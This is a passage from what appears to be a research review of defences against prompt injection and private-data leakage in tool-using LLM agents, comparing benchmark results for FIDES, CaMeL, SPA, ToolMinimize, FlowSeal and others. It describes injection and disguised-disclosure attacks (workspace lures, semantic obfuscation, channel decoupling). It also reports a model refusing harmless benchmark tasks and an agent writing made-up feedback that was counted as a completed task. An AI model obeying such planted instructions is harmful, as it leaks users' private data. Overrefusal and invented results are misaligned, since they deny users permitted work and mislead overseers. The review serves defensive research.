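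None of the benchmark results above isolates the effect of plain field selection, and AgentDojo would be a hard test for it. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the user asks for the number of appointments they have on a certain day and a summary of each description. The attack is in one of the descriptions, so code that selects the right fields would still pass it to the agent. If the user had asked only for the number of appointments, a calendar tool that returned just the start times would have left the attack out, however the attacker worded it.

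## Benchmark tests of planners that work without reading tool results

An attacker can keep rewording an attack until a filter fails to recognise it, but rewording doesn't help against a planner that receives only a variable name in place of the tool result. In benchmark tests of such planners, very few attacks succeeded, but the agents completed fewer tasks. The drop was large with models from 2024 and smaller with stronger models, and one 2026 test found no drop.

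### How the FIDES tests worked

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, averaging five runs of each setting. FIDES hides a field only if showing it would raise the context's label. The attack was a fixed message from an attacker who knows which tools the agent has. Most of the tests used GPT-4o, and some also used o1, a reasoning model. Both models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones.

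The tests compared four planners:

- The basic planner reads every tool result.
- The tool filter chooses the tools for a task in advance, then reads every result.
- The variable-passing planner sees a name in place of each untrusted field and can never open it.
- FIDES hides the same fields, but it can open them or put questions about them to a quarantined model.

AgentDojo doesn't specify which data an agent should trust, so Costa and colleagues based their labels on where its attacks appeared. If a type of field contained at least one attack, they labelled every field of that type untrusted. An attack in one email body therefore made all email bodies untrusted, including those from the user's coworkers.

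They ran every planner except the tool filter both with and without policy checks. For most of the consequential tools, they used a trusted-action policy that ignored the labels of the call's arguments. Emails and chat messages could also be sent under the permitted-flow policy if they contained no untrusted link.

### How many attacks succeeded

Costa and colleagues reviewed the attacks that AgentDojo counted as successful and removed those they judged to have done no harm.

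| Planner (GPT-4o) | No checks, AgentDojo's count | No checks, after review | With checks, AgentDojo's count | With checks, after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 160 | 152 | 20 | 0 |
| Tool filter | 25 | 20 | – | – |
| FIDES | 23 | 21 | 3 | 0 |
| Variable-passing | 12 | 0 | 14 | 0 |

Hiding every untrusted field stopped the attacks without any policy checks. FIDES let 21 attacks through because nothing prevented its planner from opening a variable and following the instructions inside. Twenty of them were in the Slack and banking settings, where tasks most often require the planner to read something.

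The paper doesn't give the total number of attacks. It says almost all of them succeeded against the basic planner, but AgentDojo has at least 629 cases, so 152 successes is at most about a quarter. The rate was higher in Slack, where 60 successes in 105 cases would be 57%.

The zeros depend partly on which cases the review removed. In some, a policy had blocked the attacker's tool call, but AgentDojo checked only that the agent had attempted it. In others, the policy allowed the action, such as creating a calendar event with no participants. The third group is more concerning because the user still received the attacker's advice. In one case, the attack made the agent tell the user that a place was "incredibly gorgeous and worth a visit". Costa and colleagues excluded such cases because the attack changed no tool call and leaked nothing.

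The labels also made a result of zero easier to reach, because they came from the benchmark's own attacks, so no attack could appear in a field that FIDES trusted. In a real system, somebody has to predict which fields an outsider can write to, and FIDES would show its planner any field they missed. The result is therefore good evidence that FIDES enforces its policies when the labels are right, but it doesn't test whether people can label data correctly.

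It also does not cover false values. The checks ignored the labels of arguments, so Dana's agenda could still have gone to an attacker's address taken from a hidden field.

### The cost in completed tasks

The table gives the share of tasks each planner completed when there was no attack. The means give each setting equal weight.

| Setting | Model | Basic, no checks | FIDES, no checks | Basic, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
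|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | GPT-4o | 75.0% | 63.5% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Workspace | o1 | 70.0% | 77.5% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | GPT-4o | 70.0% | 50.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Travel | o1 | 82.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | GPT-4o | 98.8% | 65.0% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Banking | o1 | 96.2% | 78.8% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | GPT-4o | 93.3% | 63.8% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Slack | o1 | 87.6% | 79.0% | 17.1% | 54.3% |
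| Mean | GPT-4o | 84.3% | 60.6% | 41.9% | 50.0% |
| Mean | o1 | 84.0% | 77.6% | 44.4% | 60.8% |

FIDES without checks performs 23.7 percentage points worse than the basic planner with GPT-4o, and 6.3 points worse with o1. Costa and colleagues write both gaps as percentages. They give the first in their evaluation and the second in their introduction, in a sentence that doesn't name the model.

Replacing an undefended agent with the secure version would lose 34 points with GPT-4o and 23 with o1 (the first column of results compared with the last). The two earlier figures don't measure this full loss, because FIDES without checks still let attacks through.

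When policy checks are required, hiding data usually helps the agent complete more tasks. FIDES's completion rate was 8 points higher than the basic planner's with GPT-4o and 16 points higher with o1. Travel tasks were an exception with both models. Many of them use tools that the policy allows even after the agent has read untrusted text, so the checks barely lowered the basic planner's completion rate, and it avoided the difficulties of working with variables.

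FIDES with checks completed about as many tasks under attack as without an attack. The undefended basic planner completed 72% of the users' tasks under attack, compared with 50% for FIDES with checks, but it also carried out some of the attackers' instructions.

#### Which tasks a better model can recover

Costa and colleagues also divided the data-independent tasks by whether they need a quarantined model to extract or summarise something.

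| Setting | No reading needed | Quarantined model needed | Data-dependent | Completed by FIDES with o1 and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 0.0% | 90.0% | 10.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 18.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 19.0% | 38.1% | 42.9% | 54.3% |

A perfect model should be able to complete every task in the first two groups. These groups make up 95% of workspace tasks and 90% of travel tasks. o1 completed far fewer, so a better model could recover much of the loss there. In banking and Slack, the two groups make up about 56% and 57% of tasks, which is close to the share o1 completed. FIDES did complete some data-dependent tasks and fail some that were not data-dependent, but most of the remaining loss in banking and Slack probably comes from the design.

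With o1, FIDES gained 17 points without checks and 11 with them, even though the researchers had tuned its instructions on GPT-4o. The basic planner did about equally well with either model, so o1's advantage came from handling hidden data better. GPT-4o could write a good question for the quarantined model and use the answer, but did not do so consistently.

The variable-passing planner should complete almost no travel tasks, because all of them involve reading tool results. But it scored 43% with GPT-4o, partly because the model guessed the right hotel without seeing any ratings, and 2% with o1. The paper says that o1 did well with this planner, but the reported results contradict that.

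### Why planners fail when results are hidden

Many of FIDES's failures happened because the policy worked as intended, as in the banking tasks that require the agent to follow instructions in a file. A label-based policy treats a user's own instructions the same as an attacker's if outsiders could have written to the file.

Other failures were mistakes by GPT-4o, which confused variable names and passed the wrong data to a tool. It also read data it didn't need. In one Slack task, the planner listed all the channels even though the user had named the channel. Because the list was untrusted, the policy blocked the next step.

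A planner may also act on too little information. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to change their password if there was a suspicious transaction. FIDES showed its planner the amounts and dates but hid the descriptions. The planner decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without opening the payment's description. AgentDojo counted this as a success, but the same reasoning could have led the agent to change the password over an ordinary rent payment.

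### Telling the planner about the rules

The FIDES planner has no information about which policies apply, so it can't predict that an unnecessary read will block a later step. Prudentia, an extension of FIDES by Kolluri and colleagues, gives the planner this information. Each tool's description includes the tool's policy, and the planner tracks its own label. Before reading a variable, the planner must give a reason and list the tool calls it expects to make afterwards.

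They also argue that earlier comparisons were unfair because an undefended agent acts without asking the user, whereas products such as coding assistants usually ask before a consequential action. They therefore made the basic agent request approval for every such action. The secure agents asked only when a call would break a policy or, in Prudentia's case, when the planner requested the user's endorsement of some data.

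| Model | Basic, unlimited approvals | Basic, no approvals | FIDES, no approvals | Prudentia, no approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.2% | 28.0% | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 62.5% | 24.3% | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 70.1% | 32.8% | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 72.3% | 35.1% | 57.1% | 72.7% |

With GPT-5, Prudentia completed as many AgentDojo tasks without human help as the basic agent did with unlimited approvals. It seems to have avoided most of the needless reads. The extra instructions made GPT-4o worse, so this approach depends on a capable model. FIDES improved less, and with GPT-5 it was still 15 points behind the basic agent with unlimited approvals.

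When the researchers allowed unlimited approvals for every agent, GPT-5 needed 52 approvals across the tasks it completed with the basic agent, 41 with FIDES and 7 with Prudentia. Fewer requests might make people more likely to read each one. The researchers didn't test this, because they assumed users would approve every legitimate request and reject every attack.

Hiding tool results made the agents more expensive to run. With GPT-4o, a FIDES task cost 1.6 to 4.3 times as much as a task with the basic agent and policy checks, depending on the setting. A Prudentia task cost about 4 to 10 times as much. The planner reads less of each result, but it reads long instructions about variables and takes more turns. Kolluri and colleagues did not try to reduce these costs.

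#### Hiding text on web pages

Prudentia did better still on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent browses copies of GitLab and Reddit that contain planted instructions. The researchers labelled all user-written posts and issue descriptions untrusted and hid them, but left buttons and text boxes visible. The labels depend on who can write the content, so the result isn't circular in the way the FIDES test is.

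Attacks diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site, but never diverted Prudentia. Prudentia also completed at least as many user tasks as the basic agent in every comparison. With o3-mini on Reddit, it completed 58%, compared with 25% for the basic agent. The planted text often confused the basic agent even when the attacker didn't fully succeed.

However, the benchmark has only two user tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post. Neither requires the agent to read what other people have written, so they are ideal for a planner that can't see it.

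### CaMeL on five models

Peters-Gill and colleagues (October 2026) tested CaMeL, whose planner writes the whole program before any tool runs. They adapted AgentDojo so that an orchestrator gives work to two to four specialised agents. They compared agents without CaMeL, agents that each run CaMeL, and multi-CaMeL, which also separates instructions from data when one agent calls another.

Each attack rate in the table comes from 949 cases, and the completion rates are for 97 tasks without an attack.

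| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | Attack success, individual | Attack success, multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, individual | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
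| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

The mean attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with individual CaMeL and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro account for most of the 12.9%. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so multi-CaMeL lowered that model's task completion by about 21 points without preventing any attack in the test.

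So AgentDojo's fixed attacks are now too weak to measure how much CaMeL protects the best models. Other attacks may still work on GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues found successful attacks on every model it tested.

The researchers also tested task completion on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment.

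| Model | No CaMeL | Individual CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

The drop in completed tasks does seem to shrink as models improve. On both benchmarks, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 with multi-CaMeL completed at least three-quarters as many tasks as they did without CaMeL, while the other three models completed between about a quarter and two-thirds as many. But the trend isn't steady, since individual CaMeL lowered Fable 5's score on AssetOpsBench by about 21 points, more than it lowered GPT-4.1's. With only five models and margins of error of 5 to 10 points, it is hard to predict how large the drop will be for the next model.

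Fable 5's AgentDojo results are also unusual in that the model refused many harmless tasks, possibly because it recognised a benchmark about attacks. The paper reports refusals on 52 of the 97 tasks. These can't all have occurred without CaMeL, since the model completed 67 tasks in that setting. On the 45 tasks with no reported refusals, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

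All these tests ran without data-flow policies. A user who added rules about where data may go would probably lose more tasks.

#### Plans that don't fit the data

Most failures happened because the planner had committed to a program too early. In some, a tool result showed that another step was needed, but the program had no branch for it.

The program may also continue with the wrong data. On AssetOpsBench, an agent sometimes couldn't find readings for the requested machine or period and returned readings for a similar one. The calling agent's program used them without detecting the substitution. An ordinary planner would have read the reply, though it might have missed the substitution too.

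In another example, a user asked the agent to read Dora's and Eve's websites and send each of them feedback. With multi-CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the feedback into its program before fetching either site. It told Dora that it was "very impressed with the clean design" and that the content was informative. Apart from the planted attack, her site contained only an email address and a sentence saying whose site it was. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the task as completed, so completion rates may include some made-up answers.

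### Stricter checks and successive requests

In *SPA* (August 2026), the planner also writes a program without seeing tool results, but SPA checks the labels of the whole program before running it. It also checks every argument, which the FIDES tests do not. If one tool call would use data less trustworthy than the tool requires, SPA rejects the entire program and doesn't ask for another.

SPA also saves results for later requests. The planner receives a description of each saved result but not its contents, and the result keeps its label. Suppose an agent reads an invoice on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay. If the account number was labeled untrusted on Monday, it still has that label, so SPA can block the payment.

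To test this, the researchers split each AgentDojo task into two to five successive requests. They used GPT-5.4 nano, a small model.

| Design | Tasks completed, single request | Attack success, single request | Tasks completed, successive requests | Attack success, successive requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved contents visible, no label checks | – | – | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| Saved contents hidden, no label checks | 53.0% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 0.3% |
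| Saved contents hidden, with label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Hiding saved contents from the planner lowered the score by only about 3 points. When an earlier request had saved the result a later plan needed, the plan retrieved it about 95% of the time without label checks and 90% with them. A short description of a saved result is therefore usually enough for the planner to find it.

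The label checks reduced task completion much more, by 24 points on single requests, and prevented four successful attacks out of 949. They rejected about half of the plans, usually because a plan passed untrusted tool output to a tool that required trusted data. Many ordinary tasks involve this step, such as paying the amount on an invoice.

The count of four attacks understates the value of the checks. Most of AgentDojo's attacks try to give the planner new instructions, which it never sees in this design. The checks are meant to stop false values, such as a changed account number, and AgentDojo has few attacks of that kind. The benchmark is also a weak test of attacks that wait for a later request, as the researchers acknowledge. The 0.2% may be too high, because it amounts to about two cases, and AgentDojo recorded two successes for plans that SPA had rejected.

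An agent that can recover from a rejected step should fail fewer tasks. *APPA* tests agents that can do this and reports that they completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks, with no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs. It used different benchmarks and policies from SPA, so the difference from SPA's 29% may have causes other than recovery.

### Operating a computer without seeing the screen

Foerster and colleagues tested their version of CaMeL on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. In their version, only a quarantined vision model sees the screen, although an agent that clicks and types in ordinary software would seem to need to see it constantly.

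With general instructions, the system solved 11 of 60 tasks within three attempts. The researchers then told the planner to plan a screen check before each action and to prepare alternatives for common problems, such as a cookie banner or a failed click. The system then solved 35 tasks, which shows that better preparation could make up for much of the planner's inability to see the screen.

The paper's main claim is that the design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. That figure is for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five attempts at each of 109 tasks, which appear to be the ones the undefended agent had solved. The secure version solved 28% of them on the first attempt. The researchers limited the undefended agent to 15 steps, and it solved 37.7% of OSWorld tasks, compared with a published 58.1% with 50 steps. The loss would probably be larger if measured against an agent with more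 steps.

The paper also reports a 19% improvement for UITars, a small open model, but this compares the secure version's score over three attempts with the undefended agent's ordinary score. On its first attempt, the secure version solved 81 of 369 tasks, compared with 90 for the undefended agent. That is a small loss, although the secure version also had help from a separate, much stronger planner.

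The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of vision model. Systems built on three very different vision models each solved between 65% and 68% of the same 60 tasks with five attempts. GPT-5 did best of nine planners compared on 17 tasks, solving 12. The weaker planners left out alternatives for unexpected screens or had no good strategy for a complicated program.

A FIDES-style planner, which chooses one step at a time, did about as well as CaMeL when each had five attempts. But it used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, while CaMeL used 1.88 times as many, because the FIDES-style planner processed the full history again at every step.

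## Measurements of sensitive data entering and leaving the context

An agent that looks up a person's address may also receive their phone number, which the task doesn't require (needless intake), and may later send that number to someone (onward leakage). Output minimization limits needless intake directly, but it limits onward leakage only by giving the agent less to pass on. Most published measurements count the data that leaves the context, so the evidence that smaller tool results protect privacy is largely indirect.

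### How intake limits leakage

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, consider an agent that reads data with one tool and sends some of it with another. $D_{total}$ is everything the first tool returns, and $D_{trans}$ is what the agent sends. $D_{int}$ is what the user wanted to send, and $D_{nec}$ is what the sending tool strictly needs for the task. The over-exposed data is:

$$D_{OE} = (D_{trans} \setminus (D_{nec} \cup D_{int})) \cap D_{total}$$

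The agent would over-expose Dana's phone number by adding it to the agenda email. Over-exposed data must come from $D_{total}$, so this leak can't happen if the lookup never returns the number.

However, an agent sometimes needs to read information it shouldn't send. To reschedule a meeting, it may need to see that Dana has a hospital appointment on Thursday, but the other participants need only the new time. Output minimization can't remove the appointment without making the task fail, so another safeguard has to keep it out of the message.

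To measure over-exposure, Lin and colleagues built four agents, using 6,675 tools collected from a public marketplace as a guide. The agents ran on GPT-5.1 and had 121 tool functions in total. The researchers identified 608 chains of calls that could carry data from a reading tool to a third party. For each chain, a model wrote about five requests that asked the agent to send only certain fields. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to email a payment date and amount to an auditor, and the agent also sends the card number and security code.

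| Unit | Total | With over-exposed data |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of tool calls | 608 | 347 (57.1%) |
| Requests | 3,035 | 1,158 (38.2%) |
| Fields sent in those 1,158 requests | 2,756 | 1,803 (65.4%) |

The last figure covers only the requests in which something leaked, although the paper's introduction describes it as a share of all transmitted fields. The overall share must therefore be lower. The researchers also filled the agents' files with simulated personal data and wrote requests that led to a third party, so 38% is not an estimate for everyday use.

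Lin and colleagues blame the leaks partly on tools that return too much. But they didn't repeat the requests with narrower tool results, so the experiment doesn't show how many leaks returning less would prevent. They also don't report what share of the returned fields was unnecessary.

### Giving the agent less to leak

AgentDojo's own data-theft attacks mostly target data in tool results that the attacker controls, such as a security code in an email. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) instead tests attacks that target personal details the agent saw earlier in the task. The researchers used AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks and planted instructions to email an outsider details such as the user's balance, address or password.

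Across six models, the attacks succeeded in about 20% of cases on average, and in 40% for Llama 4 (17B), the highest rate. An attack counted as successful if any of the requested data leaked. Success depended heavily on what the attacker asked for. Requests that left out the password succeeded in 93% of cases with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Requests for the password alone failed on every model except Llama 4. When the attacker asked for the password and one other item, GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the password in 18.75% of cases and Llama 4 in 12.5%, while the other models never revealed it.

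Alizadeh and colleagues think safety training made the models less likely to leak passwords. If so, output minimization adds more protection for ordinary details, such as an address, which the models leaked much more often. These models are all old, so the rates are probably out of date.

The researchers then added 32 banking tasks and tested GPT-4o on all 48. About 15% of attacks succeeded, and the rate was higher when the user's task involved retrieving account or profile information. In those tasks, the attacker's request resembles the user's, which may make it more convincing. Those tasks may also bring more personal data into the context, but the study doesn't separate the two explanations.

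None of the defences tested trims tool results. The tool filter, which withholds tools the task doesn't need, reduced attack success to 3.1% on the original tasks and close to zero on the larger set. Trimming alone might achieve less, because a hijacked agent that still has the account lookup tool could call it again for the missing details.

#### Filtering the user's data in advance

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with no attacker, comes closest to directly testing smaller inputs. It has 246 tasks on working copies of Reddit, GitLab and a shopping site. Each task comes with a chat, email thread or set of notes that mixes relevant information with irrelevant, sensitive details the agent should leave out. In one task, the agent must comment on a code change after reading a conversation that also mentions a colleague's upcoming absence. GPT-4o checked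 every action for the sensitive details.

The table shows the share of tasks with a leak and the share completed, both by default and with a system prompt that explained what counts as sensitive and gave worked examples.

| Model | Leaks, default | Leaks, privacy prompt | Completed, default | Completed, privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.2% | 8.5% | 45.5% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.9% | 17.9% | 34.1% | 32.1% |
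| GPT-4 Turbo | 25.2% | 10.6% | 48.0% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 11.8% | 7.7% | 33.3% | 29.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.8% | 6.1% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.8% | 6.5% | 35.0% | 30.9% |

Models leaked most in tasks that required long texts. At least one model leaked data in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a Reddit post, but in only 1 of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. Claude completed only 12 of the 114 Reddit tasks, which may partly explain its low leak rate, because an agent that fails before it writes anything has little chance to leak.

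The researchers also tried two filters with the GPT-4o agent. One used GPT-4o to minimize the user's data before the agent started, and the other checked the agent's output for leaks. The counts below are out of 246 tasks. The agent saw each web page either as text alone or as text with a screenshot.

| Protection | Leaks, text only | Completed, text only | Leaks, with screenshots | Completed, with screenshots |
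|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 107 | 89 | 112 |
| Filter before the task | 39 | 96 | 35 | 105 |
| Filter on the output | 38 | 92 | 36 | 102 |
| Privacy prompt | 20 | 98 | 21 | 102 |

Filtering the data in advance prevented more than half of the leaks. The privacy prompt prevented more, with a similar reduction in completed tasks, and Zharmagambetov and colleagues call the filters unsatisfactory. The two methods could also be used together, but the researchers didn't test this. The remaining leaks suggest that the filter often failed to remove irrelevant details. The result is encouraging for output minimization, although the data came with the user's instruction and not in a tool result.

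### Checking what the agent sends

Other defences act on outgoing tool calls rather than the context, like the minimizer in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' firewall study. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) first measured how much these calls reveal. Three models were given 20 everyday requests containing personal information, such as a question about the weather near the user's doctor. By default, 81% to 88% of tool calls carried at least one sensitive item that the tool didn't need. An instruction to protect privacy cut this to 36% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only to 76% for Llama 3.3 70B.

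The samples are small. Llama's fall from 81.0% to 76.2% is consistent with a change in one call out of 21. More importantly for output minimization, the study measures only the data that agents send. The sensitive items came from the user's request, so smaller tool results wouldn't have removed them.

#### Rewriting the arguments

ToolMinimize, the software that Li and Xu built, intercepts each call before the tool runs. It detects sensitive items in the arguments, mostly with text patterns, and gives the call a privacy cost:

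$$PC = \sum_j S(p_j) \cdot E(f) \cdot N(p_j, f)$$

$S$ is the sensitivity of item $p_j$, from 1 to 4. $E$ depends on who runs the server $f$ that hosts the tool and ranges from 0.2 for software on the user's device to 1 for an outside company without a data agreement. $N$ is 0 if the tool needs the field containing the item and 1 if it doesn't.

Suppose an agent asks an outside service for the weather at a cancer hospital, giving the hospital's name and full address. The name has a sensitivity of 4, and the street address and postcode have 3 each, for a total of 10. ToolMinimize generalizes the location to "New York, NY", which reduces the total to zero. It can also delete an optional field, substitute an invented value in the right format, or shorten a value such as a map coordinate. It uses the tool's schema to determine what data is necessary. If the schema doesn't specify this, it generally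 treats required fields as necessary and optional ones as unnecessary.

ToolMinimize reduced the privacy cost by 81.2% to 92.0% on 307 calls generated by the three models, and by 79.0% with 25 public tool schemas that had no notes on necessity. The median delay was under 2 milliseconds.

The paper reports that every live task remained valid, meaning only that the rewritten arguments fitted the schema and kept the minimum necessary fields. When Li and Xu ran 20 scenarios against simulated services, 16 gave an equivalent result. The other four were map requests from which ToolMinimize had removed an address needed for the route. The cost reductions count only the items ToolMinimize detected, and its basic version found 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses.

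Another weakness is that the basic version treats the whole body of an email as necessary, so it would leave Dana's phone number in the agenda email and record no unnecessary disclosure. An optional step has GPT-4o judge each item in the text separately. This raised the reduction on live calls to between 85.1% and 95.6%, but added about 0.8 seconds per call.

#### Disclosures disguised as work

ToolMinimize assumes that nobody is trying to manipulate the agent. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, study outsiders who get private data by giving the agent plausible work. In their running example, Jane's agent holds Mark's mental health diagnosis, and his ex-wife Emily wants it. She has three ways to get it:

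- **Collaborative workspace lure:** Emily shares a page about Mark with a blank section and asks Jane's agent to add its notes.
- **Semantic obfuscation:** Emily lists true and false statements about Mark and asks the agent to delete any that don't match its records. The entries it leaves reveal the truth.
- **Channel decoupling:** Emily emails the agent to reply only with "completed", while a shared page tells it to write down the details of Mark's case.

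The researchers say these attacks need no prompt injection. That is fair for the first two, because Emily openly asks for the work she wants. But channel decoupling relies on instructions in a shared page, which are hard to distinguish from an indirect prompt injection.

The tests covered 105 scenarios, each run three times, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent. One existing defence was a detailed prompt that told the agent to verify the requester's identity and obtain the data owner's consent. With this prompt in place, older attacks extracted 1.9% to 3.0% of the sensitive items, while the new ones extracted 43.8% to 75.6%. The agent makes these checks when it recognises a request for information, and a request to tidy a list doesn't look like one.

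Output minimization would also work poorly against these attacks, because it keeps whatever data the task needs, and the attacker chooses the task. For example, an agent told to correct a list of statements about Mark's health has to read his health records.

#### Enforcement outside the model

Shim and colleagues propose FlowSeal, a defence that uses secrecy labels. The data owner or the system first registers each sensitive record with its owner and permitted recipients. Ordinary code then intercepts every tool call and notes which records the agent has seen. When the agent writes or shares something, the code allows trusted destinations and blocks blacklisted ones. For any other destination, it sends the proposed text and the relevant records to a separate model, which returns only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED".

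The agent can't skip this check, no matter how Emily describes the work. The researchers prove that protected data can reach an unauthorised destination only if the separate model wrongly outputs "SAFE".

| Measure | Consent prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Items leaked, collaborative workspace lure | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Items leaked, semantic obfuscation | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Items leaked, channel decoupling | 43.8% | 2.2% |
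| Harmless tasks completed | 44.7% | 72.4% |

A simpler consent prompt allowed a slightly larger share of harmless tasks (75.9%) but leaked 31.8% of items under the workspace lure. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, semantic obfuscation extracted 34.7% of items from an agent protected by PrivacyChecker and none from an agent protected by FlowSeal. PrivacyChecker asks a model to judge each flow of information but doesn't block the call itself.

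Code ensures that the check happens, but much of the protection still depends on the separate model. When a rule that approved everything bound for an unknown recipient replaced that model, the workspace lure extracted 24.9% of items. A rule that blocked everything reduced this to 1.3%, but the agent completed no harmless tasks. FlowSeal is also overcautious. When the data owner was willing to consent, agents using FlowSeal asked for consent less often than agents using the other defences in that test, and shared 32.7% of the items they should have shared, compared with 61.0% to 85.6%.

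In Costa and colleagues' algorithm for FIDES, ordinary code checks the policy before each tool call and stops the run if the call fails the check. The model proposes the call but plays no part in the check. Shim and colleagues are therefore incorrect when they say that FIDES leaves all policy enforcement to the model, which would make it vulnerable to their attacks. The permitted-flow policy should stop an agent from writing Mark's diagnosis on a page Emily can read, provided the diagnosis has the right label.

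Semantic obfuscation would be harder for FIDES to stop, because the agent writes nothing secret. To stop it, a policy would have to treat each deletion as a message to everyone who can see the page. Shim and colleagues didn't test FIDES against their attacks, so there is no measurement of how well it would stop them.

### Judging need before seeing the data

All these methods depend on someone knowing what a task needs. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, measure this by searching for the version of a prompt that reveals least while still producing an acceptable answer. For each sensitive item, such as a name or place, the search can keep it, make it more general or redact it. If $a$ is the list of choices and $\tau(x; a)$ is the resulting version of the prompt $x$, the search tries to solve:

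$$\max_a \; \text{Priv}(\tau(x; a)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Util}(\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{F}(\tau(x; a)))) \geq \gamma$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the model that answers, $\mathcal{R}$ puts the original details back into its answer, and $\gamma$ is the lowest acceptable quality. With $n$ items there are $3^n$ possible versions, or 243 for five items.

The search first tests each item alone and keeps any that the model needs. It then starts from the most heavily redacted version and restores details step by step, using a small model trained to compare the privacy of two versions to choose which to try next. The search stops at the first version that gives an acceptable answer.

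Zhou and colleagues applied this to 533 prompts from user conversations and from medical and legal tests. On the conversations, GPT-5 still gave acceptable answers with 85.7% of sensitive items redacted and another 8.6% generalized. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, the figures were 19.3% and 11.0%. Its answers may vary more from run to run, which would make some harmless redactions appear to worsen the answers.

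The study replaces each redacted name with a placeholder, and software restores the name in the answer to a conversation prompt. The 85.7% is therefore the share of items GPT-5 didn't need to read, though its answers may still have needed to contain them. This is similar to a planner passing on a variable without opening it, and the result suggests that strong models can often work that way. However, the study tested prompts from users, not tool results.

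An agent can't use the search to decide what to request, because the search needs the full prompt and a way to recognize a good answer. Zhou and colleagues therefore asked the models to choose the redactions in one step. Compared with the search results for GPT-5, the models mostly revealed too much, often by generalizing items they could have removed. Some of their choices hid more than the search's choices did and still gave acceptable answers, so the search doesn't always find the least that must be revealed.

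Models' answers to questions about privacy also don't reliably predict their behaviour. Zharmagambetov and colleagues asked models whether they could share the irrelevant details in AgentDAM's tasks. GPT-4o gave the protective answer 91.5% of the time but avoided leaks in only 63.8% of its tasks. Llama 3.3 70B gave the protective answer 81.7% of the time and avoided leaks in 88.2% of its tasks. The paper reports a large gap for every model, but the figures it uses for behaviour are the same as its task-completion scores.

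Judging which data is needed is even harder before a tool call than in these tests, where the models could read all the data. A tool's developer doesn't know what a particular user wants, as the failed map requests show, and a planner that does know can't foresee everything the result will contain. A tool can compromise by returning a few fields and letting the agent ask for more, as FIDES does when its planner opens a variable. This reduces the amount of unneeded data entering the context when the first fields are enough, but an injected instruction could prompt the agent to ask for the rest.

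The missing experiment would give the same agent the same tasks with full and trimmed tool results, and count the sensitive items that enter the context, the items that leave it and the tasks completed. The AgentRaft setup already records what each tool returns and what the agent sends, so it would need only a second run in which the tools return fewer fields. Adding the banking injections of Alizadeh and colleagues would also show whether a hijacked agent calls the tool again to fetch the data trimmed from the first result.

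## Experiments on accuracy when models see more or less tool output

Even without an attacker, a long tool result can lead a model to a wrong answer. Shorter results usually help if they keep the information the task needs. In some tests, careful selection of tool output cut a coding agent's token use by 23% to 38% without lowering its success rate. Cruder cuts have lowered accuracy, and so has leaving a result in a file for the agent to open.

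### Longer results

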